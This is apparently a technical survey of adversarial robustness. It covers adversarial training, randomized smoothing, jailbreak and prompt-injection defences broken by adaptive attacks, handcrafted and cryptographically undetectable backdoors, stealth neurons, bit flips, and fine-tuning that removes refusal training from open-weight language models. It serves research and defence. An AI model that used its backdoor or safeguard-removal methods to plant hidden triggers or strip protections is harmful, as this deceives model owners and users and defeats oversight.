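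The inner maximum has no simple formula in a deep network, so adversarial training depends on how good its attack is. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined adversarial training with another technique, and some of these were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added technique makes the training attack fail, training leaves out the examples the network needs to learn from.

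Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients in the 2017 version of adversarial training and could not disprove its claims. They measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at an L∞ distance of 0.031. At about the same distance (8/255), RobustBench lists a network trained this way at 44.04% and an ordinary network at 0%. A distilled network would do little better than the ordinary one, since the changes Carlini and Wagner needed to fool it were smaller than this on average.

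As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for this budget was 73.71%. The network comes from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale. It is much larger than the earlier ones and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so known attacks fool it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. Like every figure based on attacks, 73.71% is an upper limit on the network's true robustness.

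A second entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), shows why. It reports higher AutoAttack scores for leading networks after adding a step that discards small variations in their internal features. The step raised the 73.71% network's score to 75.28%, which would have been the record. An attack that used BPDA to get around the step reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The same happened with another network, which scored 71.07% without the step and 72.08% with it, but only 68.94% under the adapted attack. Masking once accounted for nearly all of a defence's apparent success. It can still distort the rankings, but only by a few percentage points.

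Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench lists for this budget with undefended ones. The defended networks averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, about 12 percentage points below the best undefended network. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. The 41 defended networks with an undefended counterpart of identical design were, on average, 7.92 points less accurate than their counterparts. The loss has shrunk, but the ten most robust networks were still 5.85 points below the best undefended network.

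Networks lose more accuracy on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has similarly small photographs but a hundred classes, the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a network that classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly. The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained only on L∞ adversarial examples have limited robustness to changes measured by other distances.

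### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training might still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A certificate proves that no change within a given distance alters the label, whichever attack is used. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get such a guarantee for any classifier that works well on noisy images.

The method replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f would choose most often if random noise were added to the image:

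g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value, and σ is its standard deviation. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. The label then cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

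The formula for R comes from the worst case for a change of length r, in which the border between the top class and the rest is flat and the change points straight at it. The probability of the top class then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the probability of the runner-up rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The label cannot change until these two values meet, and R is the value of r at which they do.

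For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, the top class still has a probability of at least 0.75. At 0.64, both probabilities could be 0.5, so the guarantee ends there, although the label may well be safe further out.

This argument does not depend on what the attacker knows. Someone who can read all the weights and compute any gradient still cannot find an adversarial example inside the radius, because there are none. Unlike smoothing, the random defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on the attacker's failure to cope with the randomness.

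The developer has to estimate the probabilities by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic because an unlucky sample could produce a radius that is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.993, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.23. With 10,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.6.

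On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images as correctly classified and safe up to an L2 distance of 0.5. No other certified method had worked at ImageNet's scale. But the distance is very small for a photograph. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it changes each value by about a third of one level out of 255.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out that standard Gaussian smoothing certifies only L2 distances, although researchers have developed variants for other distance measures. An L2 certificate also implies a weaker L∞ one. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 rules out adversarial examples up to an L∞ distance of about 0.012, or 3 levels out of 255. This is too small to certify robustness at the RobustBench budget of 8 levels.

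Other certified methods train a network so that a verification program can prove its L∞ robustness directly. One such network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, close to the proven figure, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. This research is still done on a small scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses distillation, which trains one network with the help of another, and judges the result by the share of images for which a verifier finds a proof. As in other recent work, both networks have seven layers and the images are small.

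Adversarial training and smoothing both depend on the weights staying the same. The robust accuracy was measured on the trained F_θ, and the certificate holds for the f whose noisy answers the developer counted, so neither applies once an attacker edits the model.

### Defences for language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for another person. Developers have proposed many defences against both and often report attack success rates close to zero.

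Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They define three levels of access, which correspond to read access, queries that return scores, and queries that return only text. The attacker cannot change the model at any of these levels. They used four kinds of attack: following gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, searching with a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

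| Defence | Approach | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
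| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

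Success rates were much lower in earlier tests, where a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues caution that the table can't be used to rank the defences, because they were tested on different benchmarks.

Most of these results did not require reading the model. The study used gradients only against RPO, where they worked slightly less well than reinforcement learning. With an image classifier, this would suggest gradient masking, but language models offer a simpler explanation. Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly, so a gradient often points to something between two words that no text can express. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable for this reason. The query-based attacks show that the defences fail at every level of access,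 but the study does not measure how much reading the weights would add.

The effect of knowing the defence is clearer with MELON. This defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of this check, because some of its injected instructions happened to take effect only in the first run. When given full knowledge of the defence, the search learned to produce such instructions, and success rose to 95%.

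Human attackers did better still, defeating every challenge in the contest. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the automated search on a subset of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all of these, and the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded. These results also mean that a defence that survives the automated attacks has not yet passed a strong test.

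Nasr and colleagues measure whether an attack exists and deliberately ignore the resources it requires. Their reinforcement-learning attack, for example, used 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, and a real service might notice and block such a user. They still see some value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attacks. They also note that training on a fixed collection of attacks failed for image classifiers too, and that only adversarial training that generated new attacks as the network learned gave meaningful robustness.

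### AI agents that attack published defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis, but some routine checks can be. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing program that screens a classifier for masked gradients before running its main attacks, partly by checking for a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results. Such a program can detect known warning signs, but it would probably have passed the noise-based detector that showed none.

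An AI agent might do more, since it can read the paper and the code and write an attack for that particular defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified versions of published defences from a student course. The agent receives a description of each defence and its code, and has to produce adversarial images that fool the defended model.

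An agent using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the student exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Both sets contain the same kind of defence, so most of the difference probably comes from working with untidy research code. Giving an agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help it much, which suggests that implementing an attack was harder than finding the idea.

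These results are a historical baseline from March 2025, not an estimate of what later agents can do. They are also weak evidence about individual defences, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions or settings that may not have been the best. A successful agent could change how researchers test new defences by attempting to break them before publication. Until now, a defence has often kept its reported robustness until an expert found time to design an attack for it.

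## Attackers who can edit the model's weights

An attacker with write access doesn't need to search for an input that the model happens to misclassify. They can change the model so that it misclassifies the inputs they choose. The three-pixel classifier from earlier shows how small the change can be. It labels an image "cat" when the margin 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.6 is positive. Suppose an attacker adds one neuron, so that the margin becomes

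2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.6 − 50 · ReLU(x₃ − 0.95)

ReLU, a standard activation function, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the third pixel is no brighter than 0.95, the neuron outputs zero and the classifier works as before. When the third pixel is fully bright, the neuron subtracts 2.5 from a margin of at most 2.4, so the label is always "dog". The classifier now has a backdoor triggered by a bright third pixel.

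A robustness test around the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gives the same result before and after this edit. The nearest "dog" image is still at an L∞ distance of 0.06, because a change of that size can't raise the third pixel from 0.5 to anywhere near 0.95. This distance is correct, but anyone who knows the trigger can still get any cat labelled "dog".

### Handcrafted backdoors

Most early backdoor attacks used poisoning, in which the attacker adds wrongly labelled images containing a trigger to the training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) instead wrote backdoors directly into the parameters of trained networks. Their attacker needs some sample images but not the original training data. They describe three possible attackers: a contractor who trains models for others, someone who republishes an altered copy of a public model, and an insider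 at a company that uses the model.

The method works because a single neuron can act as a logic gate. A ReLU neuron with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 is a "not" gate, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is an "and" gate, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. In principle, an attacker can build any condition on the input from such gates. The difficulty is adding them to a trained network without reducing its accuracy. Hong and colleagues looked for neurons that contributed little to the network's normal function, strengthened their response to the trigger, and connected them to the logit of the target class.

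The tests used handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. The altered networks assigned at least 96% of images with the trigger to the target class, and lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. The 96% figure excludes some combinations of network and trigger, either because the trigger was unsuitable or because neither this method nor poisoning worked. Each edit took between a few minutes and an hour.

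Owners can try to weaken a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on clean data. Hong and colleagues set the altered neurons to output zero on ordinary images. When a ReLU neuron is inactive, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes them. Five passes through clean data lowered the backdoor's success rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for poisoned networks.

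The results against other defences were more mixed. After pruning, which removes parts of the network that respond weakly to clean images, the backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 pruning weakened them more than it weakened backdoors planted by poisoning the training data. Hong and colleagues also tried to evade Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for an unusually small pattern that makes the network assign every image to one class. On MNIST, triggers larger than 12 by 12 pixels cut its detection rate to 10% or less, but they are more conspicuous because they cover more than 18% of the image.

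Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can stop every backdoor inserted by editing weights. An attacker who perturbs an image may be limited to changing about a thousand pixels by a few percent each, and some defences provably withstand that. An attacker who edits a network's weights can change millions or billions of them by any amount. Hong and colleagues compare the owner's task to finding an arbitrary hidden function in a compiled program. They argue by analogy, and their experiments cover only a few detectors, but later theoretical work has proved parts of the argument.

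### The one-neuron stealth attack

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) studies an even smaller edit, which adds or replaces one neuron to change the output for one trigger image. The attacker could be, for example, a disgruntled member of the development team. The owner keeps a secret set of validation images and checks that the model's outputs for them stay the same. The attacker knows roughly how many of these images there are and how widely their features vary, but doesn't know the images themselves.

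The early layers of the network turn an image into a list of n numbers, its features, and the later layers turn these into class scores. Rescale the features so that every validation image has a feature vector z of length 1 or less. The attacker picks a random direction and searches for a trigger image whose feature vector x′ points that way and has length δ. The new neuron outputs

D · ReLU( ⟨z, x′⟩ − ½(1 + γ)‖x′‖² )

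where ⟨z, x′⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, γ is a number slightly below 1, and D sets the strength of the effect. The neuron is therefore active only when

⟨z, x′⟩ > ½(1 + γ)‖x′‖²

For the trigger image, z equals x′, so the left side is ‖x′‖² and the neuron is active. With γ = 0.9, the left side has to reach 95% of that value for any other image to activate the neuron.

With many features, ordinary images almost never reach it, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n. With δ = 1/3 and γ = 0.9, a validation image with a feature vector of length 1 needs a cosine of at least 0.32 to activate the neuron. Tyukin and colleagues' bound uses a slightly lower threshold, γδ = 0.3, as a safety margin. If the attacker hits the chosen direction exactly, the chance that a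 given validation image exceeds this threshold is at most

p = [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2))] · (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The table applies this formula to 2,500 validation images.

| Number of features (n) | Typical cosine | Upper bound on the chance per image | Upper bound on the expected number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
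| 20 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 307 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0013 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.000008 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.00000006 | 0.0001 |

With 200 features, the attack has at least a 98% chance of leaving the outputs for all 2,500 images unchanged. With 20 or 100 features, the formula gives no guarantee. The guarantee also depends on how precisely the attacker can match the chosen feature vector. With 200 features, Tyukin and colleagues calculate a bound of 95.6% if the attacker misses by 1% of the vector's length, but only 10.5% if the attacker misses by 5%. Under further assumptions about how the data is spread, a second bound is 99% even for a 5% miss.

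The experiments are consistent with this. On an MNIST network with 200 features, all 20 attacks succeeded when the attacker added a neuron, and 17 of 20 succeeded when the attacker overwrote an existing one. On CIFAR-10, 13 of 20 attacks that added a neuron succeeded. That network has 128 features, but only about nine are non-zero for an average image, so the effective dimension is much lower. The CIFAR-10 network also had many neurons that an attacker could overwrite, since removing any one of 85 neurons in the attacked layer had no effect on the validation results.

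In many of the MNIST cases, the original network labeled the trigger image as the digit it resembled, and only the edited network gave it the attacker's label. The trigger images are therefore not necessarily ordinary adversarial examples.

### Bit flips in stored weights

A handcrafted backdoor or stealth neuron requires an attacker who can write exact values into the model. A bit-flip attack only inverts some of the bits that store the weights, and its effect depends heavily on which bits are inverted. For a weight of 0.01 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, inverting the lowest bit changes the value by about one part in ten million. Inverting the highest bit of the exponent multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3.4 × 10³⁶, and one such weight can swamp everything else the network computes. If the weights are 8-bit integers, one flip can change a weight by at most half the range of values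 it can take.

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes two ways to choose which bits to flip. The targeted bit-flip attack uses gradients to rank bits by their effect on the loss, and ProFlip uses a probabilistic search to keep the number of flips small. Both rely on information about the model, so an attacker who can change only a few bits is more dangerous if they can also read the model.

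An attacker can flip bits in the weights by altering the stored file, or by exploiting the memory hardware while the model is running. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses some memory cells until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring ones. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine but doesn't need permission to edit the model. However, the memory chip limits which bits they can flip.

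Bit flips can make a model useless, cause particular errors or install a backdoor. A model that suddenly fails on most inputs will attract attention, so particular errors and backdoors are more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Very large weights can also attract attention. Hong and colleagues report that their handcrafted backdoors remained more than 98% effective after the owner added random noise to the weights or limited their size, while backdoors from earlier weight-perturbation attacks did not.

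Some defences restrict weights to binary or coarsely rounded values, which limits the damage from each bit flip. According to Duan and colleagues, these defences often reduce accuracy and require the owner to retrain the model.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The company returns a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby x′ that h̃ labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is the usual standard in cryptography.

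The definition has a black-box version, in which the customer's inspector can only send queries, and a white-box version, in which the inspector can read everything. In this literature, the two terms describe the inspector's access, not the attacker's. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because an inspector who can read the model can also query it.

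Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only query it. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. To activate the backdoor, the company makes small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce such an input, so testing will not find one.

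The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the signature check is easy to find for an inspector who can read the weights. An inspector who found it would know that the model had a backdoor, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

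Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for special kinds of network. One of these, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest company draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest company draws vectors that look equally random but whose inner products with a secret vector k are all close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π · 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π · 0.6) is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign, and the label flips.

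To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones. This is the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers assumes those problems are hard. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an inspector who checks the training data will find nothing wrong.

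The result matters for robustness claims because no efficient test can reliably tell a robust classifier from one with an undetectable backdoor. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and an undetectable backdoor exists for this method. The honest classifier h then has no adversarial examples, while the backdoored classifier h̃ has one for every input. An efficient robustness test that usually passed h and failed h̃ would distinguish the two, which contradicts undetectability. Any efficient test that reliably rejects h̃ must therefore also reject nearly all the honest classifiers.

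This argument holds for inspectors with query access because the signature construction applies to any training method. The evidence is weaker for inspectors with read access. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the random Fourier features example, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no advantage, so the example does not show a classifier that looks robust but has a secret weakness.

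### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input to fewer values. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer plants a secret vector z, and adding z to an input hardly changes the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

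Even an inspector with unlimited computing time could barely detect this backdoor. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with almost equal outputs, although nobody knows which inputs they are. The statistical difference between honestly trained and backdoored networks is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 0.1 if the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold.

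With this backdoor, a change to the input leaves the output almost the same, which is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. It could help someone pass off one image as another in a matching system. It does not show that a network can hide small changes that alter its labels.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) targets ordinary trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights in the final layers and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over random guessing.

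The proof shows that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a copy that has the same kind of noise but no hidden pattern, assuming that sparse principal component analysis, a standard statistical problem, is computationally hard. The proof doesn't cover an inspector who has the original weights, since comparing the two files would reveal every change. A customer who knew how accurate the network should be might also be suspicious of an 8.5-point drop in accuracy.

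*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who only poison the training labels cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection. If training on poisoned examples installs a working backdoor, then training has learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

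Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The result assumes that the defender can get enough examples of triggers, which may be difficult in practice. It also shows that write access to the weights, or control of the training randomness, lets an attacker embed a secret that poisoned labels cannot carry.

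### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it, most obviously by fine-tuning. But Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that fine-tuning can fail completely. Anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient with respect to every weight, which means gradient descent changes nothing. The rewritten network is redundant enough that altering any single weight doesn't affect its output. An owner would probably notice that the model had stopped learning, but would still have the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked inconsistently against their attack, which didn't use this construction.

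*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that avoids running the model directly on an input that might be a trigger. In a simplified example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input. A model gets almost every input right, but a backdoor makes it return 999 for the input 10. The owner splits 10 at random into two numbers, such as 4 and 6, runs the model on each, and adds the outputs 12 and 18 to get 30. The attacker can't corrupt the answers to most random inputs without causing a loss of accuracy that the owner can measure. Repeating this with other splits protects against an occasional wrong answer.

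Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this method work when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The owner needs only query access and no assumptions about how the attacker built the model. But the method depends on a known mathematical relation between the correct answers to different inputs, and no such relation is known for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could work on real systems.

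### How perturbation defences fare against an edited model

The two papers by Goldwasser and colleagues appear to conflict on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The 2022 paper proves that smoothing rules out adversarial examples up to a certain distance from the input, even if the underlying classifier is malicious. But according to the 2024 paper, smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors.

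Both statements are correct, because a stable label can still be wrong. An attacker can edit a classifier to mislabel everything in a region around a chosen image. The classifier then gives the noisy copies the same wrong label, and the smoothing procedure certifies it. For a given noise level, the certified radius depends only on the vote, so a wrong label can get as large a radius as a correct one. The 2022 paper also warns that an attacker who knows the noise level can design triggers that need a larger change to the input. More noise would cover these triggers but make the classifier less accurate.

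Smoothing gives a valid certificate for any classifier, even a malicious one, if the owner adds the noise and counts the votes with trusted code. Buying a finished system advertised as smoothed provides no such guarantee, because the supplier could add a signature check that overrides the vote.

Adversarial training, which prepares a network only for small changes to its inputs, offers no general protection either. In the random Fourier features construction, the backdoor is in the random hidden layer, and the proof holds however the company trains the output weights, even with methods designed to produce linear classifiers with certified robustness.

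Defensive distillation has no obvious way to stop an attacker from editing the weights, although its large logits could make an edit less effective. Tyukin and colleagues set their stealth neuron to change the output by at least 50. A distilled network's logits can be dozens of times larger than an ordinary network's, so a change of 50 might be too small to alter the label. An attacker who can read the logits can make the change larger. The vanishing gradients would not protect the network either, because the search for a trigger uses the hidden features and does not pass through the softmax. These are inferences from how the methods work, not experimental results.

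Tyukin and colleagues suggest combining gradient masking with randomness to make the search for a precise trigger harder, though they acknowledge that this may not stop the attacker. They also recommend narrower layers, which reduce the number of features, and pruning, which removes redundant neurons that an attacker could overwrite.

### Checking that the weights are unchanged

The simplest protection against edits to a model is to check for them with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. Tyukin and colleagues recommend computing hashes while the model is in use. Comparing them with a trusted hash of the original file would reveal a handcrafted backdoor, a stealth neuron or the pattern that Choudhary and colleagues hide in the weights. It would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when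 the owner recorded the hash, such as one planted by the dishonest training company.

A digital signature on the file also shows who approved it. Users who check the signature can detect when an outsider has replaced a model in a public repository. However, an insider who holds the signing key can edit the weights and then sign the altered file. A second signature from a colleague helps only if the colleague can independently tell what the weights should be.

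Checking the file before loading it also gives no protection against later bit flips in memory. Hardware attestation can provide some of the missing protection. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that other software on the machine cannot read or change. The processor can sign a statement of which code and weights it loaded there, so a remote user can check which model a server is running. This prevents an administrator from swapping the model unnoticed, but the check will still pass if the approved weights contain a backdoor.

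Users who can't see the file can send test inputs and compare the model's answers with recorded ones. The stealth attack shows that a secret set of typical images is not enough. Inputs chosen so that small changes to the weights visibly alter the scores should work better, especially if they activate every neuron at least once. They would probably reveal an overwritten neuron, but they would miss an added neuron that none of them activates. No practical set of test inputs can expose the signature-based backdoor.

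Duan and colleagues' defence, ParDef, tries to make a model withstand edits to its stored file. It has three parts:

- A secret key determines how the defence reorders and rescales the network's internal channels. Doubling one channel's output and halving the weights that read it, for example, leaves the final result unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know the key should find it harder to identify the most sensitive weights.
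- An error-correcting code adds redundancy to the stored weights, so that the system can detect or repair bit flips and small changes.
- When the model runs, the defence adds random variation and does extra computation for uncertain predictions.

Duan and colleagues tested ParDef against attacks that change a few weights, many weights slightly, or whole channels or layers. They report that ParDef lowered attack success rates more than existing defences did on three image datasets, without retraining the model. Their threat model assumes an attacker who can read the protected weights and knows how the defence works, but can change the weights only within a fixed budget. It excludes changes made to the model in memory after loading. The strongest version of ParDef also keeps the secret key in a trusted execution environment, which the attacker cannot enter.

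An insider might not face these limits. If someone adds a backdoor before the defence processes the model, the defence will encode and protect the backdoor along with the rest of the model. Someone who controls the preparation step can also produce a new, validly encoded model.

Hong and colleagues suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the weights came from an agreed training procedure, which can be checked without repeating the training. In 2021, Hong and colleagues considered this impractical for neural networks, partly because the same training run can give slightly different results on the same hardware. Goldwasser and colleagues added in 2022 that the proof has to cover the random numbers, since their white-box attack changes only those and otherwise follows the agreed procedure. The customer could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together. Such a proof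 would also expose an insider with the signing key who edited the weights after training, as long as the insider didn't choose the training data, code and random numbers that the proof treats as correct.

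## Attackers who can retrain a safeguarded language model

Hashes and signatures protect a model's users from someone who secretly alters it, but they don't help when users alter the model themselves. This is normal with open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can fine-tune their own copies, often for harmless reasons such as adapting the model to a company's documents.

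Attackers in the earlier cases wanted a model to give wrong answers, whereas these attackers want correct answers that the developer tried to withhold, such as information about biological weapons. Carlini and Wagner's attacker edited a private copy of a distilled network but had no write access to the deployed one. With an open-weight language model, the attacker wants to use the private copy itself, so being able to retrain it amounts to write access.

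### Why fine-tuning undoes refusal training

Most developers rely on refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few more steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights) can remove this behaviour. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter requests and monitor users, but it loses both options once it publishes the weights.

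Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes whether the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the change as localised and shallow. An attacker who wants answers about biology, for example, only has to reverse this small change and doesn't have to teach the model the subject.

A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to keep a model's harmful capability low even after fine-tuning. It can't stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model from scratch, so any claim of resistance needs to specify the attacker's budget of training steps and data. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a household safe, which may mean only that an expert with common tools can't open the safe within 15 minutes.

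### Training against a simulated attacker

Let A(θ) be the weights that result when an attacker fine-tunes a model with weights θ, and let 𝒜 be the set of attacks within the budget. If H measures harmful capability, the developer wants to find

min over θ of [ max over A in 𝒜 of H(A(θ)) ], while keeping the model useful.

Training a model to resist simulated retraining attacks works like adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of an input image. Each simulated attack is itself a training run, so limited compute restricts the developer to short ones.

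Moving the model away from the harmful skill does little on its own to slow the attacker. Suppose the skill depends on a single weight w and is perfect at w = 1, and the attacker minimises (w − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Starting ten times farther away adds only about ten steps, because the gradient is larger there. A lasting safeguard needs a starting point from which the gradient doesn't lead to the skill within the attacker's budget.

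Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find such a point with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They first trained the model to turn its internal representations of dangerous text into random noise. They then minimised

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where the average E is over simulated attacks. The first loss, L_TR, is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and the second is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Unlike the ideal objective, this one uses the average attack instead of the worst.

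For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximizing the attacker's loss. This raised the loss for the first few steps of an attack, but it soon fell again, much as in the one-weight example. They then trained the model for high entropy, which is greatest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout each 64-step simulated attack.

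Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of compute. TAR approximates this by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it directly to the original ones.

### The first results for TAR

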